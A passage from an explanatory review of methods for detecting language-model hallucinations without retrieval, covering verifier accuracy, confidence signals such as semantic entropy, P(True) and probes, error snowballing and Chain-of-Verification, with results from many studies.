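| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The model settles the dispute in about 73% of cases, and when it does, it sides with Alice 97% of the time.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the model's verdict on Alice's score is independent of its verdict on Bob's. That is doubtful, because a model that has learned the correct score should judge both claims correctly, while one that has learned a different score may get both wrong. Without the assumption, the published rates allow Alice to win from 68% to 80% of disputes, with Bob's share rising alongside hers from 0% to 12%. At the upper end, Alice would win 87% of the disputes the model settles, which is still good but well below the 97% obtained by multiplying the rates.

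The rates suggest that the model recognises some scores it cannot recall, whether or not its verdicts are independent. Out of 100 games, it can state the score for 50 and accepts the true score for 80. Even if it accepts all 50 that it can state, it must accept at least 30 of the other 50 true scores, or 60%. It accepts only 12 of 100 false scores, so even if all 12 belong to games it cannot recall, it accepts at most 24% of the false scores for those games. Each rate has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, and the gap between 60% and 24% would disappear only if all three rates were off by the full margin in the unfavourable direction.

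However, the experimenters made the false scores by shifting the true ones by between 1 and 10 points. Some shifts may have reversed the result of a close game, so a model could reject those scores just by remembering who won. Its own wrong guesses would more often have the right winner, which would make them harder to reject. If the 12% acceptance rate also applied to those guesses, filtering would raise the precision of GPT 5.4's answers from 50% to 87%. If the model accepted half of them, precision would reach only 62%.

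### When the model judges its own answers

Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers and found almost no gap for facts. For each of 3,610 trivia questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, they sampled 128 answers from a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns it into a chatbot. The same model then judged each answer, and the probability it gave to the label "Correct" served as a score. Song and colleagues define the gap as

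gap = *J*(reweighted answers) − *J*(original answers)

where *J* is the average accuracy over all questions. To reweight the answers to a question, they multiply the probability of each one by a weight based on its score, then rescale so that the probabilities for that question add up to one. In this experiment, the weight was 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest.

Across 21 models, accuracy before filtering ranged from 6% to 46%. Filtering never raised it by as much as one percentage point, and lowered it by 2.3 points for one model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same kind of verifier often added four to seven points. Song and colleagues had expected this contrast because, in their view, whether a model answers a trivia question correctly depends only on whether it learned the fact, so checking the answer adds little.

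Davidson and colleagues reply that the models may have seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the two abilities to converge. This explanation fits poorly with accuracies of 6–46%, since convergence should make most answers correct. It could still be partly right if the models had learned some facts thoroughly and the rest hardly at all.

A more natural explanation is that the candidate answers differed. Song and colleagues' verifiers judged wrong answers that their own model found plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues' models judged errors that someone else had made up. GPT-4's trouble with subtly wrong summaries shows how much the kind of error can matter.

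The verification method may also have contributed. For Natural Questions, Song and colleagues report results only for the verifier that labels an answer without reasoning first. That verifier was unreliable even in mathematics, where it lowered Qwen-1.5-14B's accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 5.6 points, while verifiers that explained their verdicts raised it by about two. Davidson and colleagues used newer models and, in the experiments with invented facts, told them to reason before answering.

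Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations. Davidson and colleagues define a version of their score for a model's own answers, but did not test methods that filter or select among those answers. A direct test would have models judge their own mistakes partway through learning the invented facts, when they can recognise more than they can state.

The lack of a gap is also less discouraging for a verifier that can withhold answers. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another wrongly, and its verifier scores the correct answers high and the wrong ones low. Reweighting within each question changes nothing, because all the answers to that question are equally good or bad, so the gap is zero. Yet withholding the low-scoring answers would raise precision from 50% to 100%. Song and colleagues measure whether a verifier can find a better answer to the same question,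 while a withholding verifier has to identify the questions the model cannot answer.

This fits the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, where withholding inconsistent answers improved precision much more than choosing the better of two answers improved accuracy. A model that is poor at correcting its own answers can still be useful for deciding when to withhold them.

### The lean towards yes

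A verifier that accepts most of what it sees will pass many false claims. Davidson and colleagues measure this affirmation bias as the rate at which a model accepts true statements minus the rate at which it rejects false ones. The table shows acceptance rates at low and then medium reasoning effort, averaged across their results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The rates for false statements are calculated from the published rejection rates.

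| Model | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82%, 90% | 36%, 39% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 71%, 91% | 46%, 57% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 49%, 69% | 71%, 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82%, 86% | 17%, 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89%, 90% | 25%, 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78%, 63% | 44%, 37% |

At low reasoning effort, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards answering yes. More reasoning made the OpenAI models accept more statements, both true and false. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones. It was about 1.5 times as likely to accept a true statement as a false one at low effort and 1.6 times at medium effort, so the additional reasoning barely made it more selective. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted fewer statements of both kinds with more reasoning.

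The bias towards yes also depends on the material. On the 2013 basketball games, GPT 5.4 showed no such bias, accepting 80% of true scores and rejecting 88% of false ones. GPT 5.4 nano scored below chance, which is odd because a model that guessed should accept true and false statements at the same rate. The wording of the questions may have caused this. Taken at face value, nano's figures mean that using it as a filter would lower precision.

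Smaller models are the most likely to run on a phone or without a connection, so their weakness as verifiers is a practical problem. In both families, the smaller models had wider raw gaps between judging facts and generating them than the largest did, but only because their ability to generate facts fell even faster than their ability to judge them. GPT 5.4 nano often declined the open questions, which was sensible because it could answer almost none of them, but it was less cautious when asked for a verdict.

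### Reasoning can bring a fact back

A verifier may also do better than the generator because it has more time to reason. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that the stored knowledge stayed the same. They used two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions, most of which ask for a single fact and require no deduction. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one of repeated attempts was correct, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set when the model had many attempts. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not state directly.

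Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, at 26.2% against 20.6% on one set of questions and 55.4% against 45.7% on the other. Recalling related facts helped further. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the other facts from its list but not the answer.

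The related facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with web search and found that, on one question set, reasoning with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors at every stage, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A verifier that reasons before giving a verdict runs the same risk, and without search it cannot check its intermediate facts against anything outside the model.

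Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning did not help models generate facts. GPT 5.4 answered 45% of open questions correctly at both low and medium effort. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning, which low effort already includes. This explanation fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that, on one question set, filler text stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text). Basketball scores and lottery numbers may also have fewer related facts that help a model recall them than the kings of Nepal do. This suggests that reasoning will help a verifier most when the generator answered without any.

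## Signals of doubt available without lookup

A verifier that decides when to withhold an answer needs some sign that the answer was a guess. Without documents to consult, it can use the probabilities the generator assigned to its words, the model's judgment of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or the activity inside the network. These signals require different kinds of access to the model and widely different amounts of compute, and each misses some errors.

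Researchers usually rate a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC despite terrible calibration. A verifier could still use that signal if someone tested it on questions with known answers and set the threshold at 98.5%.

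### The probability of the words

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so using these probabilities as a signal of doubt takes almost no extra computation, though some commercial services hide them. An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the probabilities of their answers were a poor guide to how often the answers were right.

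Models have improved since, but a low probability can still reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. All three answers name the same city, yet none has a probability above 50%. A model that always used the same wording but was evenly split between two cities would also give its top answer a probability of 50%.

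Length also distorts a sentence's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of only 36%. The usual remedy is to average over tokens. Perplexity, a common score of this kind, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 1 when the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable.

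However, averaging can hide a guess. If a model is certain of 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence and picks the last, a date, from 365 equally likely options, the sentence's perplexity is about 1.34. It would be the same if every token had a probability of 74%, which harmless freedom in wording can easily produce. Claim-conditioned probability tries to separate the two cases. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) describes it as disregarding uncertainty about phrasing and about what to mention next, and keeping only uncertainty about the content of the claim.

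Where in the text a verifier measures uncertainty also matters. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked small Qwen3 models' uncertainty about the next token through long answers. Uncertainty jumped where the first unsupported claim began, then fell by half within a single token. Once a model has written the first word of an invented title, the rest can be quite predictable.

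### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ask a model to judge its own answer. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This takes one extra call with a very short reply. If a service doesn't provide the probabilities, a developer can ask several times and count how often the model replies "true".

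The experiments used Anthropic's pretrained models of the time, with up to 52 billion parameters. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But the models were worse at judging their own answers than answers people had written. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models. This fits the suspicion that Song and colleagues found almost no gap for facts because their models were judging mistakes they found plausible.

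Showing a model several of its own attempts helps it judge whether one of them is correct, because it can see how much they vary. In one prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model sees five "brainstormed" answers, including James Monroe, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, before it judges Monroe. Showing the attempts improved verdicts on short answers but did less for programs and worked mathematics. Ending a multiple-choice list with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A verifier stage should therefore ask the model about one answer at a time.

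Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share that were correct. The 52-billion-parameter model gave 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. A system could use this score to decline a question before drafting an answer, but not to find a single false claim in an otherwise correct paragraph, because P(IK) applies to the question as a whole.

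P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, may partly measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, researchers compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only five to seven percentage points higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right. P(IK) also transferred unevenly to other tasks. When trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing programs and 0.61 on completing stories.

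The easiest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This works in any chat window, but the signal is often weak. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three methods that compare repeated answers scored between 0.68 and 0.69.

The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot can make these signals less reliable. It damaged GPT-4's calibration, and Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in a brief experiment. They largely repaired it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, to 2.5. For a choice between two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the adjustment doesn't affect a verifier that only ranks them. Kadavath and colleagues warned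 that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment can undo.

Newer results give only indirect evidence about the effect of post-training. The finished chat models in *OpenHalDet* could still rank their own answers, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 when asked whether an answer to a question was true. Without the same test on their pretrained versions, how much ability they lost is unknown. Kalai and colleagues found overconfidence in four leading models, but their experiment did not separate the effect of post-training from other causes.

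### Agreement across samples

Comparing repeated answers requires only the model's text output. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, generates several more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support or contradict the original. One version measures how similar the sentences are, and another uses a model trained in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The reasoning, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, is that a model is more consistent when it has the relevant knowledge. Kalai's three invented birthdays would fail this check because they contradict one another.

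Farquhar and colleagues express the agreement as a number, semantic entropy, in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unscaled. It also answers once at a low temperature, and this is the answer under test.
2. A language model groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
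3. The spread over the groups gives the entropy, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups.

The standard version calculates *p* from token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of the ten answers in each group, so it needs only the answers' text, and it performed about as well. The table shows the discrete version applied to four cases.

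| Ten answers | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Groups of 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Ten with the same meaning, true or false | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

Grouping distinguishes the method from ordinary entropy. Without it, the three wordings of "Paris" would also score 1.03, as if they named three different cities.

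A threshold that suits one type of question may not suit another. A yes-or-no question has only two groups of answers, so the entropy H cannot exceed 0.69, even if the model chooses yes or no with equal probability. A verifier with a threshold of 1.0 would therefore never flag an answer to such a question.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets with LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all now old, and withheld the passages containing the answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True), even though the P(True) prompts included solved examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for stronger models.

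The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Because "1998" does not imply the exact date, the method put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts need more preparation because two versions can differ for reasons other than doubt. If a model writes a biography twice, for example, one version may cover the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times. They then calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions to score the claim. This score ranked claims better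 than P(True) did, but when the system withheld the most doubtful fifth of the claims or more, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them adds to that. Grouping takes nine comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if all ten differ, with each comparison run in both directions. The method therefore uses the most compute on the questions the model is least able to answer.

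Abstaining when sampled answers disagree also loses some correct answers, and how many depends heavily on the model. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on trivia questions in *Do I Really Know?*. The first three columns of figures show results before and after abstention, as percentages of all questions. The last shows the score per 100 questions, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

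| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0, 74.0 | 22.0, 11.3 | 11, 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9, 58.4 | 14.8, 2.1 | 36, 52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5, 14.8 | 40.5, 1.7 | −66, 10 |

The consistency check removed few of Gemma's correct answers but left half of its wrong ones. It removed nearly all of Qwen's answers, right and wrong. All three models score higher with the check at this penalty, but at a penalty of 1 it would lower Llama's score from 65 to 56. A developer who moves a consistency check from one model to another has to set the threshold again.

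Repetition is a useful sign for references too, though not a guarantee. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references and looked them up in three databases. The share classed as invented ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the references that came up in at least two runs of the same prompt, 88.9% had a match in the databases. Some of the rest probably exist too, because a web check of 75 references classed as invented found eight that were real.

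Semantic entropy is also a weaker signal when one fabrication follows another. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. The later ones had 28–34% lower entropy and were nearly four times as common, plausibly because the model builds on the first as if it were true. A threshold that catches the first false claim may well miss the later ones, but calling such detectors blind to them, as Chakrabarti does, seems too strong for a drop of about a third. If entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, the verifier would be weakened even less, because it depends on the difference between true and false claims.

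### Indirect questions

Two guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, so repeating the question reveals little. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead ask the model about something it should know if the claim is true. They took the idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them for descriptions.

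In the experiment, models first listed five publication titles for each of 200 computer science topics. A web search for each exact title, used only for grading, then established which ones existed. GPT-4 invented 47% of its 1,000 titles, and Llama 2 70B invented 66%.

For the direct check, the researchers asked the same model ten times whether a title existed and counted the yeses. For the indirect check, they asked it three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper, and then had it estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. In their example, the model confirms that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but attributes it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

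Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4, the two performed about equally, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the indirect check and 0.89 for the best direct one. Combining the two gave the best result for every model. Neither approach was much use with the smallest Llama models.

The indirect check relies on inconsistent answers about authorship, so it fails when an invented title resembles a real one strongly associated with particular authors. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists titles that almost paraphrase real papers among the recurring types of fabrication, along with author lists that recombine plausible surnames from the field.

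The check can also reject real references. A model may recognise the title of a real paper without having stored its authors, and it will then guess different names each time. Agrawal and colleagues consider this the less serious error, because most people would rather lose a real reference than cite an invented one.

A verifier that caught every citation to a nonexistent paper would still miss some bad citations. *MagTrace* (2026) examined citations for claims about the magnetic order of materials. When the model worked closed-book and cited a real paper with a readable abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 cases (17%). To catch these, a verifier would have to check the claim against what the paper found, which is harder to recall than who wrote it.

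Agrawal and colleagues called their own method "impractically expensive". Running every check on GPT-4's 1,000 titles used about 2.2 million tokens, or 2,200 per title. Naser offers a filter that needs much less computation, a small classifier trained only on the text of references. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on references from models absent from its training data. However, it measures only how invented references tend to look, not the generator's uncertainty, and their appearance may change with the next generation of models.

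References suit this technique because every paper has authors. The researchers suggest that asking for "notable, distinguishing details", such as the judge in a court case or the maker of a drug, could extend it to other claims, but they did not test this.

### Reading the network

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state or activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads such a list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

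*p*(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false.

Summarizing earlier research, Vazhentsev and colleagues report that SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, distinguished true statements from false ones with 60–80% accuracy. They also cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens and layers, and that a model may encode the correct answer even while writing a wrong one. A probe could therefore detect an error that isn't apparent from the model's text.

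A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, so it is unavailable to anyone who uses a closed model through its public interface. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, because the generator has already computed the activations. It can also run while the model is writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes this way to flag invented names and other entities. A variant, the semantic entropy probe, learns to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling and the need for truth labels.

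The main weakness of probes is poor transfer to new material. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the final hidden state to predict whether an answer was correct, and its performance dropped when the test questions came from a different dataset. The most informative layer also varies from task to task. A probe may be detecting features that accompany true statements in its training set, such as famous names, but not necessarily elsewhere. In their own comparison of 18 checking methods, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that methods using internal states often beat those using output probabilities. They also designed a new method, INTRA, which combines several layers to improve transfer.

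*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports directions in the activations of Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Strengthening these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to decline by default, and features for known entities suppress that tendency. A made-up name leaves the tendency in place, so the model correctly declines. The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. A verifier that relied on the name's familiarity would pass this answer. The same mechanism may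 help explain why Fan and colleagues' models tended to decline questions about invented works but guess about real, obscure ones.

### The signals on newer models

*OpenHalDet* lets us compare most of these signals on the same answers. The table gives its average AUROCs on eight question-answering datasets. The row for true-or-false questions uses a version of P(True), and the SelfCheckGPT row uses natural language inference.

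| Signal | What it requires | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True-or-false question | Probability of the verdict | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Five more answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers with probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
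| SAPLMA probe | Activations, labelled data | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The probe performed best or level with the best, but it had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on questions from the same dataset. The figures therefore don't measure how well it transfers to other datasets. Among the signals that need no training, perplexity was the best for the Llama models and the true-or-false question was the best for Qwen3. Even stated confidence narrowly beat SelfCheckGPT on Qwen3-14B. A developer therefore has to test the candidates on the model they intend to use, and should include those that need little compute, since repeated sampling did not reliably justify its extra compute on these questions.

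Semantic entropy scored surprisingly low, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Entropy without grouping by meaning scored higher on all four models, the reverse of the earlier result. Differences between the tests could explain this. Li and colleagues drew five samples rather than the ten that Farquhar and colleagues drew. Half of the eight datasets come with a passage or other context, and two are multiple choice, where answers vary so little in wording that grouping them makes little difference. Semantic entropy may still be the better choice for closed-book questions that need a full-sentence answer, but neither study isolates the cause.

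All four models are also small by current standards. Outsiders can usually get only text, and sometimes probabilities, from the strongest commercial models, so there is little independent evidence about those models' internal signals.

### Doubt and error

Most of these signals measure how settled a model is on an answer, which is related to truth but separate from it, so a falsehood the model has learned will pass any check based on them. The model described earlier, which confuses two people, gives 90% to a false birthday and 10% to the right one. Ten samples will most likely contain nine false dates and one correct date, with a semantic entropy of 0.33. A model that is right nine times out of ten gets the same score. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples give the false date, which makes the entropy zero.

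More sampling would not help, because it only estimates the same 90% more precisely. A probe or other classifier trained on labelled answers is a partial exception, because it can learn to recognise the kinds of question on which a model is confidently wrong. Even so, the classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.69, lower than that of semantic entropy. They infer that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary. In models that confabulate less, confident errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, so signals of doubt will catch a smaller share.

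## Keeping the verifier from copying the draft

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. If the verifier's prompt contains the draft, a false statement in the draft influences the verdict on that statement. The model may repeat or defend the error even when it would have answered correctly in a new conversation. The verifier's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether its prompt includes the draft.

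### How one error leads to another

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The paper uses "snowballing" to mean supporting an earlier error with a claim that the model can recognise as false when shown it alone.

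The researchers provoked such errors with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, flight connections and US senators. More than 95% of the time, GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" before showing any working. That word stays in the text, so whatever the model writes next has to agree with it to be coherent.

In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, averaged over the three sets. Only the senator questions test stored facts. When asked whether New Hampshire ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 named John P. Hale. When asked separately whether Hale went there, it said no, he went to Bowdoin College. GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims about senators, and ChatGPT rejected about two thirds (the paper's count gives 64%, but the printed percentage is 69%). Zhang and colleagues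 do not report how often the models rejected true claims, and a model that answered "no" to every check would have scored 100%, so the figures don't show how well either model would tell false claims from true ones as a verifier.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions. But the right answer was always "no", so a general shift towards "no" would have had the same effect. GPT-4 still made 58 errors on the other two sets, and in 55 of them it could recognise a false step in its reasoning when checking it separately. Reasoning first makes errors rarer, but an early mistake can still lead to later ones.

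Similarly, in Chakrabarti's tests of Qwen3 models on long factual answers, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was also unsupported. The risk was 1.08 times as high as after a supported claim for the smallest model, and 1.71 times as high for the model with 8 billion parameters, where it rose from about 29% to 50%. The ratio was higher for the larger model partly because the smallest model already failed on 74% of claims that followed a supported one, which left little room for an increase. Hard topics can also produce runs of errors without one error causing the next. The effect persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since one part of an answer may be harder than another.

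*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied model calls that build on one another. Over four stages, GPT-4o became 21.1 percentage points worse at detecting a false claim as the claim went from a plain statement to part of a polished conclusion. Checks between the stages lowered the survival rate of false claims by 42.2 points, using the same tools as a single check at the end. This is a good reason to verify facts before a system builds on them.

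### Chain-of-Verification step by step

Dhuliawala and colleagues designed Chain-of-Verification partly to stop a model from copying its own errors. In their example of politicians born in New York, the same model carries out all four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual, here with a list of names.
2. **Plan.** A second prompt contains the question and the draft, and the model writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
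3. **Answer.** The model answers these questions from memory.
4. **Revise.** A last prompt contains the draft with the questions and answers, and the model writes a new list. Donald Trump stays, for instance, because the model gave his birthplace as Queens, in New York City.

The third step has to recall facts, so a false draft could do the most damage there. The paper compares four forms of the method, which differ mainly in what the prompt for that step contains.

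| Form | Prompt that answers the questions | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, all questions and the answers so far | During the rewrite |
| Two-step | All questions and the answers so far | During the rewrite |
| Factored | One question | During the rewrite |
| Factor-and-revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each fact, before the rewrite |

In factor-and-revise, the model uses the extra prompt to label each fact in the draft as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with the new answer. For instance, a draft might say the US annexed Texas in 1845, and the model might answer 1836 when asked when Texas seceded from Mexico. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between. So a comparison step can raise false alarms when the question does not quite match the claim.

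For this process, Dhuliawala and colleagues count one model call for the draft, one per sentence to plan the questions, and two per fact, one to answer the question and one to compare the answer with the draft. A biography with eight sentences and 17 facts would need 43 calls, although many can run in parallel.

### What hiding the draft achieved

The experiments used Llama 65B, a model from 2023, so the results are more useful for comparing the four forms than for predicting the accuracy of current systems. The first column of figures gives precision on lists of people by profession and birthplace, from the Wikidata database. The second gives precision on harder lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The biography score is the percentage of facts that an automatic grader found supported. Multiplying it by the average number of facts gives the estimates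 in the last two columns.

| Form | Wikidata lists | Category lists | Biography score | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B alone | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

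Comparing the joint and two-step forms best isolates the effect of hiding the draft. Across the 56 Wikidata lists, Llama 65B alone gave about 33 true names and 165 false ones in total. The joint form left 23 true and 55 false names, and the two-step form left 21 and 38. Verification removed most of the false names even with the draft in view, and hiding the draft removed about 17 more, along with two true ones. The factored form left 44 false names, slightly more than the two-step form, so answering each question in isolation did not help further on this test.

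Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of true names as "relatively small". It is small compared with the fall in false names, but more than a third of the true names were lost. Only 21 remained, so at least 35 of the 56 lists had none. But fewer than one in ten of the names removed were true, so removing them improves the score under any confidence target above about 9%.

Factor-and-revise cut the estimated number of unsupported facts per biography from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. Most of the improvement over the joint form came from the separate comparison, which added 7.7 points to the score. Hiding the draft and separating the questions had added 2.9. A test with GPT-3 produced a similar result, with the score rising from 45.3 to 68.6. Estimated unsupported facts fell from 8.5 to 2.8 in that test, and supported facts fell from 7.1 to 6.2.

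Hiding the draft made less difference on MultiSpanQA, a set of short questions with several answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The joint and factored forms both raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50. Recall, the share of all the correct answers that the model gave, rose from 0.38 to 0.42 with the joint form and to 0.46 with the factored one. Removing answers cannot raise recall, so the revising step must have added some correct ones.

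### Why single questions do better

About 17% of the names on Llama 65B's Wikidata lists were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the single questions about those names. The two figures measure different things, since Hillary Clinton counts as an error on a list of politicians born in New York, while "Chicago" counts as a correct answer when the model is asked where she was born. Verification could still work because the model often had the fact it needed to reject a wrong name on its own list.

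The direction of the question probably explains much of this. A text about Clinton is likely to mention where she was born, but few texts list politicians by birthplace, and Calderon and colleagues found that models have more trouble recalling facts in reverse. Asking for a list can also lead the model to keep adding names after it has run out of good ones, with its earlier mistakes still in the context.

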